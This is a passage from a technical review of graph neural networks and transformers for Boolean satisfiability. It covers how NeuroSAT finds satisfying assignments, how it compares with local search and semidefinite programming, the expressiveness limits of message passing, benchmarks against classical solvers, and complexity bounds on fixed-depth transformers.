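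The satisfiable twin of the running example shows how information spreads. Its clauses are (a or b), (a or not b) and two copies of (not a or c). All literals start with the same vector and every clause has two literals, so after one round a literal's vector reflects only how many clauses contain it. Both a and "not a" occur twice, so their vectors are still identical. The vectors of c and "not c" differ because c occurs twice and "not c" never occurs. In the second round, the clauses containing c get different vectors from those containing b or "not b". This separates a from "not a", because "not a" occurs only in the clauses with c and a only in the others. The vectors of b and "not b" never separate, but they don't need to, because either value of b satisfies the formula when a and c are true.

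In the unsatisfiable version, a and "not a" keep identical vectors however long the network runs. Swapping a with "not a" and b with c leaves the formula unchanged, so nothing in the graph distinguishes the two literals.

### From votes to witnesses

Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on millions of SR(n) formulas, the matched pairs described in the previous section. Each formula had 10 to 40 variables, and the network ran for 26 rounds on each. They also tried an ordinary LSTM that took a list of clauses as input, but could not get it above 50% accuracy even on its training formulas.

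NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of new formulas with 40 variables, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones but only 73% of the satisfiable ones. With equal numbers of each, about 95% of its "satisfiable" answers were correct, but only about 78% of its "unsatisfiable" answers were. One would expect this imbalance from a network that answers "satisfiable" only when it has found a satisfying assignment and "unsatisfiable" otherwise.

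The way the votes change from round to round fits this explanation. On a satisfiable formula that NeuroSAT classifies correctly, nearly all literals start with weakly negative votes. A few scattered literals then turn positive, without much effect on the average. Suddenly all the votes become strongly positive, then barely change. On formulas that NeuroSAT classifies as unsatisfiable, the votes stay weakly negative for as long as the network runs, so it never predicts unsatisfiability with high confidence.

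After the switch, the votes sometimes reveal a satisfying assignment, because one literal of each variable has a clearly stronger vote than the other. This method is unreliable because each vote compresses a vector of 128 numbers into one. The full vectors are more informative. They are mixed together before the switch, but afterwards they form two separate clusters, one for the true literals and one for the false.

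To recover the witness, Selsam and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering method, to find the centres of the two clusters, Δ₁ and Δ₂. For each variable x they then compared two sums of squared distances:

- from x to Δ₁ plus from "not x" to Δ₂
- from x to Δ₂ plus from "not x" to Δ₁

The smaller sum determines which cluster x belongs to, and the negation of x goes in the other. The method does not establish which cluster stands for true, so the researchers checked both possibilities against the formula. This gave a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, nearly as many as the 73% that NeuroSAT had classified correctly.

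The clustering step cannot solve the formulas itself, because it never uses the clauses. Luck is also an implausible explanation, because two blind guesses would almost never find a satisfying assignment. Forty variables have about a trillion possible assignments, and *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* gives a median of only seven satisfying assignments for SR formulas with up to 40 variables.

### Larger formulas and other problems

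SR(n) formulas with 200 variables have 2^160 times as many possible assignments as the largest formulas in training. NeuroSAT solved under 10% of the satisfiable ones with the 26 rounds used in training, and 25% with about four times as many rounds and no further training. A formula counted as solved only when the researchers recovered a satisfying assignment, so a shortcut that predicts just the label could not have produced this result.

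Selsam and colleagues also tested problems that did not come from their generator. They drew 100 small graphs from each of six random-graph models, with an average of ten nodes and 17 edges, and asked four kinds of question about them:

- Can k colours be assigned to the nodes so that neighbours always differ?
- Are there k nodes that are all connected to one another?
- Are there k nodes such that every other node is next to at least one of them?
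- Are there k nodes that touch every edge?

The researchers tried three values of k for each question and translated all 7,200 problems into SAT. Of these, 4,888 were satisfiable, and they had on average more than two and a half times as many clauses as the 40-variable training formulas. NeuroSAT solved 85% of the satisfiable problems within 512 rounds.

The researchers compared NeuroSAT with survey propagation, a hand-designed algorithm that also passes messages between literals and clauses. Survey propagation did not converge to a satisfying assignment for any of the 4,888 problems, and they concluded that NeuroSAT had learned a qualitatively different algorithm. However, survey propagation was designed for large random formulas, and solvers normally use it to fix a few variables, then simplify the formula and run it again. Its failure does not show that the problems were hard. The graphs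 were small, and colouring ten nodes with three colours takes only about 30 variables in the standard encoding. An ordinary local search would have been a more informative comparison.

### A continuous version of MaxSAT

The clusters show that NeuroSAT finds witnesses, but they don't show how it finds them. *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota, 2024) compares NeuroSAT's behaviour with semidefinite programming, which gives approximate solutions to MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible.

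Each variable has the value 1 or −1, and t is whichever of these stands for "true". The clause (a or b) then gets the score (3 + t·a + t·b − a·b)/4, which is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. Finding the assignment with the highest total score is as hard as MaxSAT. Semidefinite programming makes the problem easier by replacing t and each variable's value with vectors of length one, and each product with an inner product, which is larger the more closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Vectors can turn gradually, so a solver can improve the total in small steps. At the end, it makes a variable true if its vector has a positive inner product with t.

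For the satisfiable twin of the running example, the four scores add up to 3 + (t·c + a·c)/2. The total reaches 4 when a and c both point in the same direction as t, which makes both variables true. The terms containing b cancel because b's value doesn't matter. For the unsatisfiable version, all the vector terms cancel and the total is always 3, just as every assignment satisfies exactly three of the four clauses.

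Hůla and colleagues used a simplified NeuroSAT with random starting vectors and 16 numbers per vector instead of 128, which also reached 85% accuracy. They then removed the voting part and classified formulas only by how clearly the literal vectors separated into two clusters. Accuracy stayed at 85%, so the clusters contained essentially all the information behind the network's answer.

Next the researchers ran the network on several hundred random 2-SAT formulas and calculated the semidefinite score of its vectors after each round. The score rose from round to round but levelled off below the value that a semidefinite solver reached. Part of this gap may come from the measurement, because NeuroSAT has no vector for t and the researchers substituted the average of the vectors for the literals that ended up true. When they let a solver continue from the network's final vectors, most of the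 gaps closed, and in the example they plotted, the products involving t changed most.

A rising score is only weak evidence that NeuroSAT uses this particular algorithm, because any method that steadily improves an assignment would tend to raise it. Two other results suggest that NeuroSAT does something more effective than increasing this score. When the researchers adjusted the vectors directly to optimise a similar objective for clauses of any length, without a trained network, they classified about 65% of formulas correctly. A network trained on that objective instead of on yes-or-no labels reached about 73%, well below NeuroSAT's 85%.

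They also compared the network with belief propagation, a message-passing algorithm that estimates how often each variable is true among the witnesses. In a single run, belief propagation solved 42% of satisfiable 40-variable formulas and the network solved 80%. On formulas describing logical circuits, the figures were 0.5% and 85%, so the network was not simply imitating belief propagation.

The researchers used the comparison to improve the results. They could run the network several times on the same formula, because different random starting vectors often led to different assignments. They also borrowed a technique called decimation from belief propagation. It fixes the variables whose vectors are closest to the typical "true" or "false" vector, simplifies the formula, and runs the network again. With 16 starts and one round of decimation, the share of satisfiable 40-variable formulas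 solved rose from 80% to 94%. With 32 starts and no decimation, it was 89%. On 9-by-9 Sudoku puzzles, 16 starts and one round of decimation raised the share solved from 17.5% to 51.5%.

The same three researchers and two others continued the work in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*. Most of their networks learned to output assignments, unlike NeuroSAT, which had only yes-or-no labels. The researchers counted the unsatisfied clauses after every round. A random assignment leaves about 21 clauses unsatisfied in a 40-variable SR formula. The networks reduced this number quickly in the first few rounds and more slowly after that. On unsatisfiable SR formulas, the best possible result is one unsatisfied clause. A network trained on formulas with up to 40 variables reached it for 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas with 40 variables and 91% of those with 100. This is good evidence that the network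 was maximising the number of satisfied clauses.

Some runs got stuck, and different starting vectors could lead to different final assignments. Semidefinite programming does not have this problem, because every local optimum of its objective is also a global one. The function the network optimises must therefore have local optima that are not global.

### A variant of local search

Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Learning in the Wild*, describe NeuroSAT's algorithm in discrete terms. When they ran NeuroSAT for 500 rounds on satisfiable 3-SAT formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables, about 98% of the variation in the literal vectors lay along two directions. A literal's position along the main direction gave its truth value, positive for true and negative for false. A variable's two literals received contradictory values 2% to 7% of the time on average, depending on the type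 of formula.

After the first round, the assignment was exactly the majority vote, in which each variable takes the sign it has in more clauses. This follows from the design, because when all clauses have three literals, a literal's vector after one round can depend only on how many clauses contain it. Majority voting is a particularly good start on formulas built around a hidden assignment, for the reason given in the previous section. NeuroSAT solved all the formulas of this kind that Shoham and colleagues tried.

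In later rounds, a variable's distance from zero along the main direction reflected what SAT researchers call support. A variable has support if its literal is the only true one in some clause, so flipping the variable would make that clause false. In successful runs, NeuroSAT placed most unsupported variables near zero and was most likely to flip these. In failed runs, distance matched support less closely.

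Shoham and colleagues also added a single clause to formulas with 1,000 variables and about 15,000 clauses. The clause contradicted three variables whose values were the same in every witness, so it made the formula unsatisfiable. NeuroSAT moved those three variables into the uncertain zone near zero. The researchers saw this consistently in 100 plots, which they judged by eye. This is what one would expect from local search, which changes variables in unsatisfied clauses.

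From about round 30, NeuroSAT flipped fewer than two variables per round on average, which resembles WalkSAT, a classical version of the local search described in the previous section. Shoham and colleagues changed WalkSAT's rule to favour variables with little support, as NeuroSAT does, and the modified version converged about 1.5 times as fast. NeuroSAT still needed fewer steps than either version. In the first 30 rounds, when the assignment improved fastest, NeuroSAT flipped tens of variables per round, and the researchers make no claim about what guided these changes.

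The two accounts are compatible because a vector can move gradually while the truth value read from it flips all at once, and both describe a process that improves an assignment through local changes. Neither provides an exact algorithm that reproduces NeuroSAT's runs. Both explain why NeuroSAT, like any local search, cannot prove a formula unsatisfiable, because it has no systematic way to rule out assignments, such as DPLL's backtracking.

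### Whether extra rounds amount to search

A network can run for many steps without the later ones contributing anything. Komissarov (2026), in *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, found this in a network for Sudoku and graph colouring that repeatedly eliminates candidate values, guesses, and backtracks when it meets a contradiction. On Sudoku puzzles, it filled in nearly the whole grid in its first pass. On a set of harder 6-by-6 puzzles, it solved 76.1% whether it had 5, 15 or 60 rounds, and replacing restarts with backtracking made no difference. In all 43 failures, the first pass had already eliminated a value that the solution needed.

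Each of these rounds is a complete pass through a network followed by a search step, while NeuroSAT's rounds take place inside the network. But the same test applies to both. If extra rounds contribute to the result, running more of them should change which problems the network solves.

NeuroSAT passes this test. On 200-variable formulas, extra rounds raised the share solved from under 10% to 25%. These rounds must have been improving the assignment, because the network did not need them just to carry information across the graph. In SR formulas of this size, a variable occurs in about 23 clauses on average, so nearly every part of the formula can influence every literal within a few rounds.

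Komissarov's results on graph colouring were closer to NeuroSAT's. When the network had to colour a random graph with no colours given in advance, the first pass settled very little, and backtracking increased the share solved by an average of 2.9 percentage points. Sudoku clues can determine the whole solution, whereas an uncoloured graph initially favours no colour over another. SR formulas also start with no values filled in, although their clauses can favour one value of a variable over the other.

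Extra computation has limits, however. On denser graphs, where Komissarov's network had solved nothing, a twelvefold increase in the search budget raised the share solved to only 1.9%. Training the network on four times as many sample solutions per graph raised it to 15.2%. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* reports a similar result for satisfiability. With up to 100 rounds, a network trained on formulas with at most 40 variables solved 79% of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, 17% with 200 and 3% with 400. One trained on formulas with up to 100 variables solved 36.5% of those with 400.

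The benefits of longer runs also level off. One version of the network rounded its vectors to true or false at regular intervals. Its accuracy on 100-variable formulas rose from 55% with 10 rounds between roundings to about 78% with 50, and stayed near that level up to 100 rounds. Restarting from new random vectors can help by leading the network to a different assignment. A network solved about 68% of satisfiable 40-variable formulas with one start and 25 rounds, and about 86% with five starts and 125 rounds.

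### NeuroUNSAT: the same design with different data

Selsam and colleagues trained the same architecture on another dataset and got a network, NeuroUNSAT, that worked quite differently. Each unsatisfiable formula in this dataset contained one of three small unsat cores, which are sets of clauses that are unsatisfiable by themselves. The cores had between three and nine clauses, and the largest encodes the claim that three pigeons can each have a place in two holes without sharing.

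To make a pair of formulas, the researchers first flipped one literal in an unsatisfiable core to make it satisfiable. They then added random clauses and flipped a literal in the last one, as in SR(n), to get the satisfiable formula. Finally, they restored the original core to get the unsatisfiable formula.

NeuroUNSAT classified 100% of the test formulas correctly. Its votes became strongly negative when a formula contained a core, whereas NeuroSAT never classified a formula as unsatisfiable with confidence. The literals of the core also formed their own cluster in 98% of cases. NeuroUNSAT learned to recognise the cores instead of searching for satisfying assignments.

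Finding a core proves that a formula is unsatisfiable. In this dataset, a formula with none of these three cores is satisfiable, but other formulas can contain different contradictions. NeuroUNSAT's perfect score therefore came from a shortcut, while NeuroSAT's 85% came from a search that could also solve larger formulas and other kinds of problems.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the architecture to predict, for each literal, whether any witness makes it true. This network was also accurate, but it made reasonable predictions within a few rounds and showed no sudden switch. The architecture could therefore learn different methods, depending on the training data and objective. Selsam and colleagues found no evidence that any of these networks had learned a general way to prove formulas unsatisfiable. As far as they could tell, NeuroUNSAT had only memorised a few patterns in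 the graph.

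## Limits of graph networks on satisfiability

NeuroSAT solved a smaller share of formulas as they grew, and it never confidently classified a formula as unsatisfiable. A graph network can fail for several reasons. It may compute identical vectors for a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one, in which case training cannot separate them. It may be unable to carry information between distant parts of a formula. Even without these problems, it may learn a worse search method than the ones people wrote by hand.

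### Formulas that message passing cannot tell apart

The Weisfeiler-Leman test, published in 1968, compares two graphs by repeatedly relabelling their nodes. On formula graphs like NeuroSAT's it works as follows:

1. Give every literal one colour and every clause another.
2. Give each node a new colour that records its old colour and the colours of its neighbours, counting a literal's negation separately from its clauses.
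3. Repeat until a round no longer splits any group of nodes with the same colour.
4. Count the nodes of each colour. If the counts differ, the graphs are different. If they match, the test cannot tell the graphs apart.

A message-passing network updates each node's vector from its own vector and its neighbours' vectors, just as the Weisfeiler-Leman test updates each node's colour from its own colour and its neighbours' colours. If all literals start with one vector and all clauses with another, nodes with the same colour always have the same vector. The network must therefore give the same answer for any two formulas that the test cannot distinguish.

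The running example has a satisfiable partner of this kind, which results from exchanging "not b" in its second clause with c in its third:

- unsatisfiable: (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or c), (not a or not c)
- satisfiable: (a or b), (a or c), (not a or not b), (not a or not c)

Setting a to true and b and c to false satisfies the second formula. In both formulas, a and "not a" each occur in two clauses, and the other four literals each occur in one. Every clause contains one literal that occurs twice and one that occurs once. The first round therefore gives the literals two colours, and no later round splits them further. NeuroSAT must get one of the two formulas wrong. It also cannot produce a witness for the second formula, because a and "not a" have the same vector and a witness must make exactly one of them true.

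The formulas differ in where certain walks end. In the first, one walk goes from a through (a or b) to b, then to "not b", then through (a or not b) back to a. In the second, the corresponding walk ends at "not a". Message passing detects only the colour of the last node, and a and "not a" have the same colour.

*On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (Peltonen and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives a similar pair with six clauses and shows that stronger tests also fail. These tests colour groups of nodes instead of single nodes, and researchers have built networks that match them. For every n, there are two 3-SAT formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that the test with groups of n nodes cannot tell apart, so no fixed group size is enough for all formulas. The size of these formulas grows only in proportion to n.

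The proof uses a connected graph in which every node has an odd number of edges. The first formula states that each edge can be given a direction so that an even number of edges leave every node. Each edge leaves exactly one node, so the outgoing counts add up to the total number of edges, and the formula is satisfiable exactly when that total is even. The second formula "twists" one edge, which must now leave both of its ends or neither. This changes the parity of the sum and reverses the answer. If the graph is so well connected that removing a few nodes cannot break it up, the test never locates the twist. Some neural solvers set variables one at a time, but even after they have set a number proportional to n, ordinary message passing may be unable to tell whether the rest of the formula is satisfiable.

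This limit has little to do with computational difficulty. The pair above belongs to 2-SAT, which is easy to solve. Peltonen and Wattenhofer point out that groups of four nodes are enough to distinguish all planar formulas (those whose graphs can be drawn without crossing edges), even though planar SAT is NP-complete. A network that can distinguish two formulas must still determine which one is satisfiable.

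To find out how often the limit matters, they took satisfiable formulas, ran the basic test, and added clauses forcing all literals of the same colour to have the same value. If this made a formula unsatisfiable, no ordinary message-passing network could output a satisfying assignment for it. Nearly all random formulas stayed satisfiable. In random 3-SAT, three rounds of the test were almost always enough, even with 5,000 variables. The few failures included 2% of the formulas that encode the problem of finding a group of fully connected nodes in a random graph.

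Formulas from the International SAT Competition, which include many industrial problems, gave a very different result. Only 234 of 448 passed, and 38 of the 69 families had at least one failure. All 11 formulas in one of the two families about multiplier circuits failed, as did 28 of 35 scheduling problems. The sample excluded files above 10 MB, so the results are weak evidence about the largest industrial formulas. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for solving a formula, because a network could have different vectors for all the literals and still choose the wrong values.

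One remedy is to start each node with random numbers. These distinguish the literal a from "not a", and in principle they let a network detect that a walk has returned to its start. Cardillo, Khyari and Straccia (2025), in *MILP-SAT-GNN*, proved that for any finite dataset, some network of their type with random starting values can approximate the correct answers as closely as desired. A lookup table would also satisfy that guarantee, and the theorem does not show that training would find such a network or that the network would work on new formulas.

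### Too many messages for one vector

Even when a network can distinguish all the literals, it may lose information as it passes messages between them. In a large random 3-SAT formula near the satisfiability threshold, each literal shares clauses with about 13 others, and each of those with about 13 more. After three rounds, a literal's vector depends on roughly 2,000 literals, and the number keeps multiplying. NeuroSAT has 128 numbers per vector to hold this information. The resulting loss is called over-squashing, and it means that a change at a distant node has almost no effect on the vector.

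Skenderi (2025), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers*, relates over-squashing to the curvature of the formula's graph. Curvature here is a number for each edge that reflects how well the neighbourhoods of its two ends connect with each other. A strongly negative value marks a bottleneck, an edge that many messages have to cross because there are few ways around it. For an edge between a literal that occurs in d clauses and a clause with k literals, where both numbers are at least two, the curvature is at least

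2/d + 2/k − 2.

Short cycles through the edge can raise this value, but they are rare in large random formulas. Near the threshold of 3-SAT, a literal occurs in about six clauses, which gives 2/6 + 2/3 − 2 = −1. Near the 4-SAT threshold of about 9.93 clauses per variable, a literal occurs in about 20 clauses, and the value is −1.4. Skenderi proved that as clause density grows without limit, the curvature of a typical edge approaches 2/k − 2. Adding clauses or making them longer therefore worsens the bottlenecks.

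The step from curvature to over-squashing relies on an earlier theorem by Topping and colleagues, which shows that influence across an edge fades when its curvature is close enough to −2. The limiting curvature is −4/3 for 3-SAT and −3/2 for 4-SAT, so only formulas with much longer clauses get close to −2. For the formulas in the experiments, the theory makes over-squashing plausible but does not prove it occurs.

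In the main experiment, Skenderi trained NeuroSAT to output assignments and then changed only the test graphs, rewiring them to make their curvature less negative. The share of problems solved rose from 69% to 82% on 3-SAT, from 44% to 69% on 4-SAT, and from 73% to 90% on SR formulas. But each edge in these graphs places a literal in a clause, so rewiring changes the formula, as Skenderi acknowledges. Each step in the published pseudocode adds a literal to a clause, which can only make the clause easier to satisfy. The rewired formulas may therefore have been easier for any solver. Running an ordinary local search on them would have shown how much of the gain came from better communication between nodes.

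Skenderi also compared ways of predicting NeuroSAT's error on four datasets. Average clause density had a correlation of 0.32 with the error, while a measure combining density with the mean and variance of curvature reached 0.98. But there are only four data points, and the 4-SAT dataset, which had by far the highest error and the highest value of the measure, accounts for most of the correlation. Among the other three, 3-SAT had the highest error but the lowest value of the measure. Giving networks the curvature as an additional input did not consistently improve them. This is not surprising, because curvature is nearly the same on every edge of a dense random formula and so adds little information.

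### Comparison with classical algorithms

For several years, researchers tested graph networks on different datasets and often compared them only with other networks. *G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023) made comparisons fairer by reimplementing several designs and training them on the same seven kinds of formula. On SR formulas with 10 to 40 variables, every design classified more than 93% correctly. When the designs were trained and tested on formulas with 40 to 200 variables, NeuroSAT classified 78% correctly and the others between 66% and 77%. Changing the graph representation made little difference.

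In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) compared these networks with classical algorithms. They generated random 3-SAT formulas with densities from 3 to 5 and random 4-SAT formulas with densities from 8 to 10, and tested whether each solver could find a satisfying assignment. They included 4-SAT because classical algorithms can solve typical 3-SAT formulas almost up to the satisfiability threshold but stop further short of it on 4-SAT. Testing only 3-SAT would hide some differences between solvers.

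The two networks, NeuroSAT and QuerySAT, trained on formulas with 16 to 256 variables. NeuroSAT learned here by reducing a penalty for unsatisfied clauses, which worked much better than training it to copy a solver's satisfying assignments. QuerySAT proposes an assignment at every step and receives feedback on how well that assignment satisfies the clauses. Both networks ran for twice as many rounds as the formula had variables.

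The graph networks' main classical rival was focused Metropolis search, a local search that picks a random unsatisfied clause and a random variable in it. It flips the variable if this does not increase the number of unsatisfied clauses, and otherwise flips it with a probability that shrinks as the increase gets larger. Simulated annealing is similar, but it picks variables from the whole formula and gradually becomes less likely to accept flips that increase the number of unsatisfied clauses.

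The table gives the percentage of satisfiable formulas that each method solved. The last two columns give the estimated highest density at which the method would solve typical formulas as their size grows without limit. For comparison, the satisfiability thresholds are 4.267 and 9.931.

| Method | 3-SAT, 16–256 variables | 4-SAT, 16–256 variables | 3-SAT, 512 and 1,024 variables | 4-SAT, 512 and 1,024 variables | Highest density, 3-SAT | Highest density, 4-SAT |
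|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5 | 47.5 | 71.1 | 15.3 | 3.8 | at most about 8.1 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4 | 66.6 | 89.6 | 60.0 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8 | 82.6 | 95.3 | 81.3 | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 100.0 | 95.2 | 99.8 | 98.6 | 4.2 | 9.8 |

The researchers counted a formula as satisfiable if any of their methods solved it, and extra-long runs of focused Metropolis search supplied most of these solutions. This probably overstates that method's performance a little, but simulated annealing also beat both networks in all four sets of formulas. The networks were also slower. Excluding training, NeuroSAT took about 15 seconds on average to run on 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables and QuerySAT took 134, while each local search took less than 2.

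Survey propagation, which had failed on all the small graph problems in NeuroSAT's original evaluation, did well on large formulas. Skenderi and colleagues estimated the highest densities it could handle at 4.2 and 9.7. They explain that its equations assume few short cycles, but small formulas have many.

The networks' poor results are more likely to come from training that produced a less effective local search than focused Metropolis search, at least for sizes and densities where the search has to be good. Over-squashing may contribute, but focused Metropolis search solves nearly all formulas by choosing its flips from one unsatisfied clause and the clauses that share the chosen variable. A network that had learned this method well would have little need to send detailed information across the formula. Indistinguishable literals cannot explain the results, because three rounds are almost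 always enough to separate the literals of random 3-SAT formulas.

### Why unsatisfiable formulas are harder

A network can use an unreliable method to find satisfying assignments, because checking an assignment against the clauses exposes any mistake. An answer of "unsatisfiable" can't be checked this way, because justifying it requires ruling out every assignment.

In *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability*, Chen and Yang (2019) argued that graph networks are badly suited to proving formulas unsatisfiable. DPLL simplifies the formula after each guess, and clause learning adds new clauses, so the graph changes as the solver runs. NeuroSAT applies the same update to the same graph in every round. They concluded that such a network cannot simulate these solvers but can simulate WalkSAT, which changes only the assignment. To show that it can simulate WalkSAT,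 they hand-built message functions that set a clause's vector to zero when the clause is unsatisfied, then swap the vector of one literal in an unsatisfied clause with the vector of that literal's negation.

The argument is weaker for DPLL than for clause learning. DPLL only removes clauses and literals, and a network could represent this on a fixed graph by marking nodes as inactive. Learned clauses are harder to represent because they have no nodes in the original graph. The WalkSAT construction also needs fresh random numbers and a way to pick one literal from the whole formula, and NeuroSAT's updates provide neither. Chen and Yang stressed that they had not proved that graph networks cannot recognise unsatisfiable formulas.

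*Graph Neural Reasoning for 2-Quantified Boolean Formula Solvers* (2019) describes networks trained on formulas that must be satisfiable for every setting of some of their variables. A solver refutes such a formula by finding a setting of those variables that makes it unsatisfiable. The networks fitted their training data well but did only slightly better than chance on new formulas. Later work tried, in part, to explain this failure.

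Later work has answered part of the open question. Peltonen and Wattenhofer's theorem implies that no message-passing network with uniform starting vectors can recognise all unsatisfiable formulas without error, because some of them look identical to satisfiable formulas to such a network. For the same reason, it cannot recognise all satisfiable formulas without error, so this limit doesn't explain why unsatisfiable ones are harder.

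Complexity theory offers a better explanation. If the number of message-passing rounds grows polynomially with the size of the formula, so does NeuroSAT's computation. If such a network provably recognised every unsatisfiable formula, NP would equal coNP, by the same reasoning that Yehuda and colleagues applied to data generators. A network that searches for satisfying assignments can be useful without such a guarantee.

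The argument does not rule out that graph networks could learn to refute many unsatisfiable formulas, as ordinary solvers do, but the experiments give little sign of it. Li and colleagues compared the networks with classical solvers and found that the networks learned something like greedy local search but struggled to learn backtracking. The obstacle is different in 2-SAT, where every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof. A network with uniform starting vectors cannot recognise even the running example as unsatisfiable, because it cannot distinguish a chain of implications that returns to a from one that reaches "not a". A transformer does not have this problem because it reads the names of the variables.

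## Transformers that answer without writing out steps

A transformer that answers directly is limited mainly by its depth. NeuroSAT can run for any number of rounds, but a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers and must answer after the last one. Whether it can solve satisfiability problems this way depends on what it could compute with the best possible weights and on which weights training finds. Trained weights can perform much worse than the best possible ones. On SimpleLogic, for example, BERT solved the problems with hand-set weights but not reliably with trained ones.

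### How many steps a fixed depth allows

A transformer keeps a vector for every symbol of its input. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then transforms the result. All positions update at the same time, using only the results of the previous layer. A longer formula therefore adds parallel computation but no sequential steps, so a 12-layer transformer answers after 12 successive updates however many clauses the formula has.

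*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single layer cannot reliably perform two lookups in a row. Suppose the input lists everyone's mother and everyone's profession, and the task is to find the profession of John's mother. The answering position receives weighted sums of the entries. In a single layer, what the list of professions adds to these sums cannot depend on who John's mother is, so the sums would have to encode the whole list. With n people and n possible professions, that takes n log₂ n bits. The layer can pass on at most H(d + 1)p bits, where H is the number of attention heads (parallel attention operations), d is the number of values each head returns, and p is the number of bits per value. With 12 heads, 64 values per head and 16 bits per value, the layer must get some questions wrong once there are more than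 about 1,200 people. Following two arrows in an implication graph is the same kind of task. The proof does not depend on any unproven conjecture, but it does not work for two or more layers.

Peng and colleagues bounded the memory needed to simulate deeper transformers. They assumed that the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A program can then simulate a layer with little memory by going through the input and keeping a running total. When a later layer needs a value from an earlier one, the program recomputes it instead of storing it. Each layer adds a similar small amount of memory, so for any fixed number of layers the total grows only logarithmically with the input length. The problems solvable with this much memory form the class L. An algorithm with this limit can store a fixed number of positions in the input, but not a list of all the points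 it has visited in a graph.

### Why 2-SAT may be out of reach at fixed depth

Solving 2-SAT by searching the implication graph requires solving reachability, the problem of deciding whether a graph's arrows lead from one point to another.

Reachability also translates into 2-SAT. To test whether a path leads from s to t, the translation makes each point a variable and each arrow from u to v a clause (not u or v). It then adds clauses that force s to be true and t to be false. If there is a path, s being true forces t to be true, so the formula is unsatisfiable. If there is no path, the formula is satisfied when s and every point reachable from it are true and all other points are false. A transformer that solved 2-SAT at every size could therefore be used to solve reachability at every size.

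The class NL contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with logarithmic memory if it may make lucky guesses. Reachability is in NL because an algorithm can guess the next point at each step and remember only where it is. Reachability and 2-SAT are both NL-complete, so if either were in L, L and NL would be equal. Peng and colleagues concluded that, unless L = NL, no fixed-depth transformer with the precision they assumed solves 2-SAT at every size.

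The conclusion also follows if TC⁰ differs from NL, which is a weaker assumption than L differing from NL because TC⁰ lies inside L. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates can solve, when each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are 1. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) showed that transformers with logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to precision far beyond anything practical. Complexity theorists generally believe that TC⁰ and NL differ, but nobody has proved it.

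Even if the conjectures are true, they do not determine the problem size at which a particular transformer starts to fail. They also do not imply that a transformer that writes out intermediate steps will fail, because each symbol it writes starts another pass through all its layers.

### Doubling the path length

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can solve reachability if its depth grows with the logarithm of the number of points. A chain of eight implications shows why:

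a → b → c → d → e → f → g → h → not a

Following one arrow per round from a would take eight rounds. It is faster to work on all pairs of points at once. Let B₀(i, j) be true if i and j are the same point or an arrow leads from i to j. Each round then combines the paths from the round before:

Bᵣ₊₁(i, j) is true if, for some k, Bᵣ(i, k) and Bᵣ(k, j) are both true.

Each round doubles the length of the paths covered. In the example:

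- Round 1 joins pairs of arrows, which gives paths from a to c, from c to e, from e to g and from g to "not a".
- Round 2 joins these into paths from a to e and from e to "not a".
- Round 3 joins the two halves into a path from a to "not a", so a cannot be true.

A chain of 1,000 arrows takes ten rounds. The shortest path between two points in a graph of n points has fewer than n arrows, so log₂ n rounds (rounded up) are always enough.

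In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each round takes two layers. The first checks every midpoint for every pair of points, and the second determines whether any midpoint worked. Another 18 layers prepare the input and read off the answer. A transformer with 32 layers can therefore handle up to 128 points, the number of literals in a 2-SAT formula with 64 variables. With 80 layers, the limit is 2.1 billion points. Solving 2-SAT would also require building the table from the clauses and checking every variable, which should take only a few more layers.

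However, the construction needs a lot of working space. Its input is the full table of arrows followed by n³ blank symbols, one for each combination of i, k and j. That is about 2.1 million blanks for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so memory would become the limit long before depth did. The proof also assumes an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest. It requires precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length.

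Graph networks cannot use this method because they pass messages only along edges. According to *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), transformers need logarithmic depth for connectivity, while message-passing networks need polynomial depth.

Doubling also requires each implication to have a single condition. SimpleLogic rules can have several, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that transformers of logarithmic depth cannot solve such formulas in general unless NC = P. That would mean every problem in P could be sped up enormously by parallel computation. This fits Vompa and Tammet's finding that their network needed many more layers once rules had several conditions.

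### When training finds the algorithm

Training doesn't necessarily find the doubling method, even where it would fit. For example, the small 2-SAT transformer in the next section learned something closer to a truth table.

Experiments by Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that trained transformers can make good use of depth. They trained networks to track the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, a task that also requires more than a fixed depth under standard conjectures. For each depth, they recorded the longest series on which the best network stayed at least 95% accurate. Their fitted curve rises from about 23 rearrangements with 6 layers to about 310 with 24. Making a six-layer network eight times as wide raised the fitted length only from about 9 to about 30.

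The choice of training data also matters for graph connectivity. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes. The network had to mark every pair of nodes as connected or not, and it did so almost perfectly on new random graphs. But it almost never marked all the pairs correctly in graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques (groups in which every node is linked to every other), and adding layers did not help.

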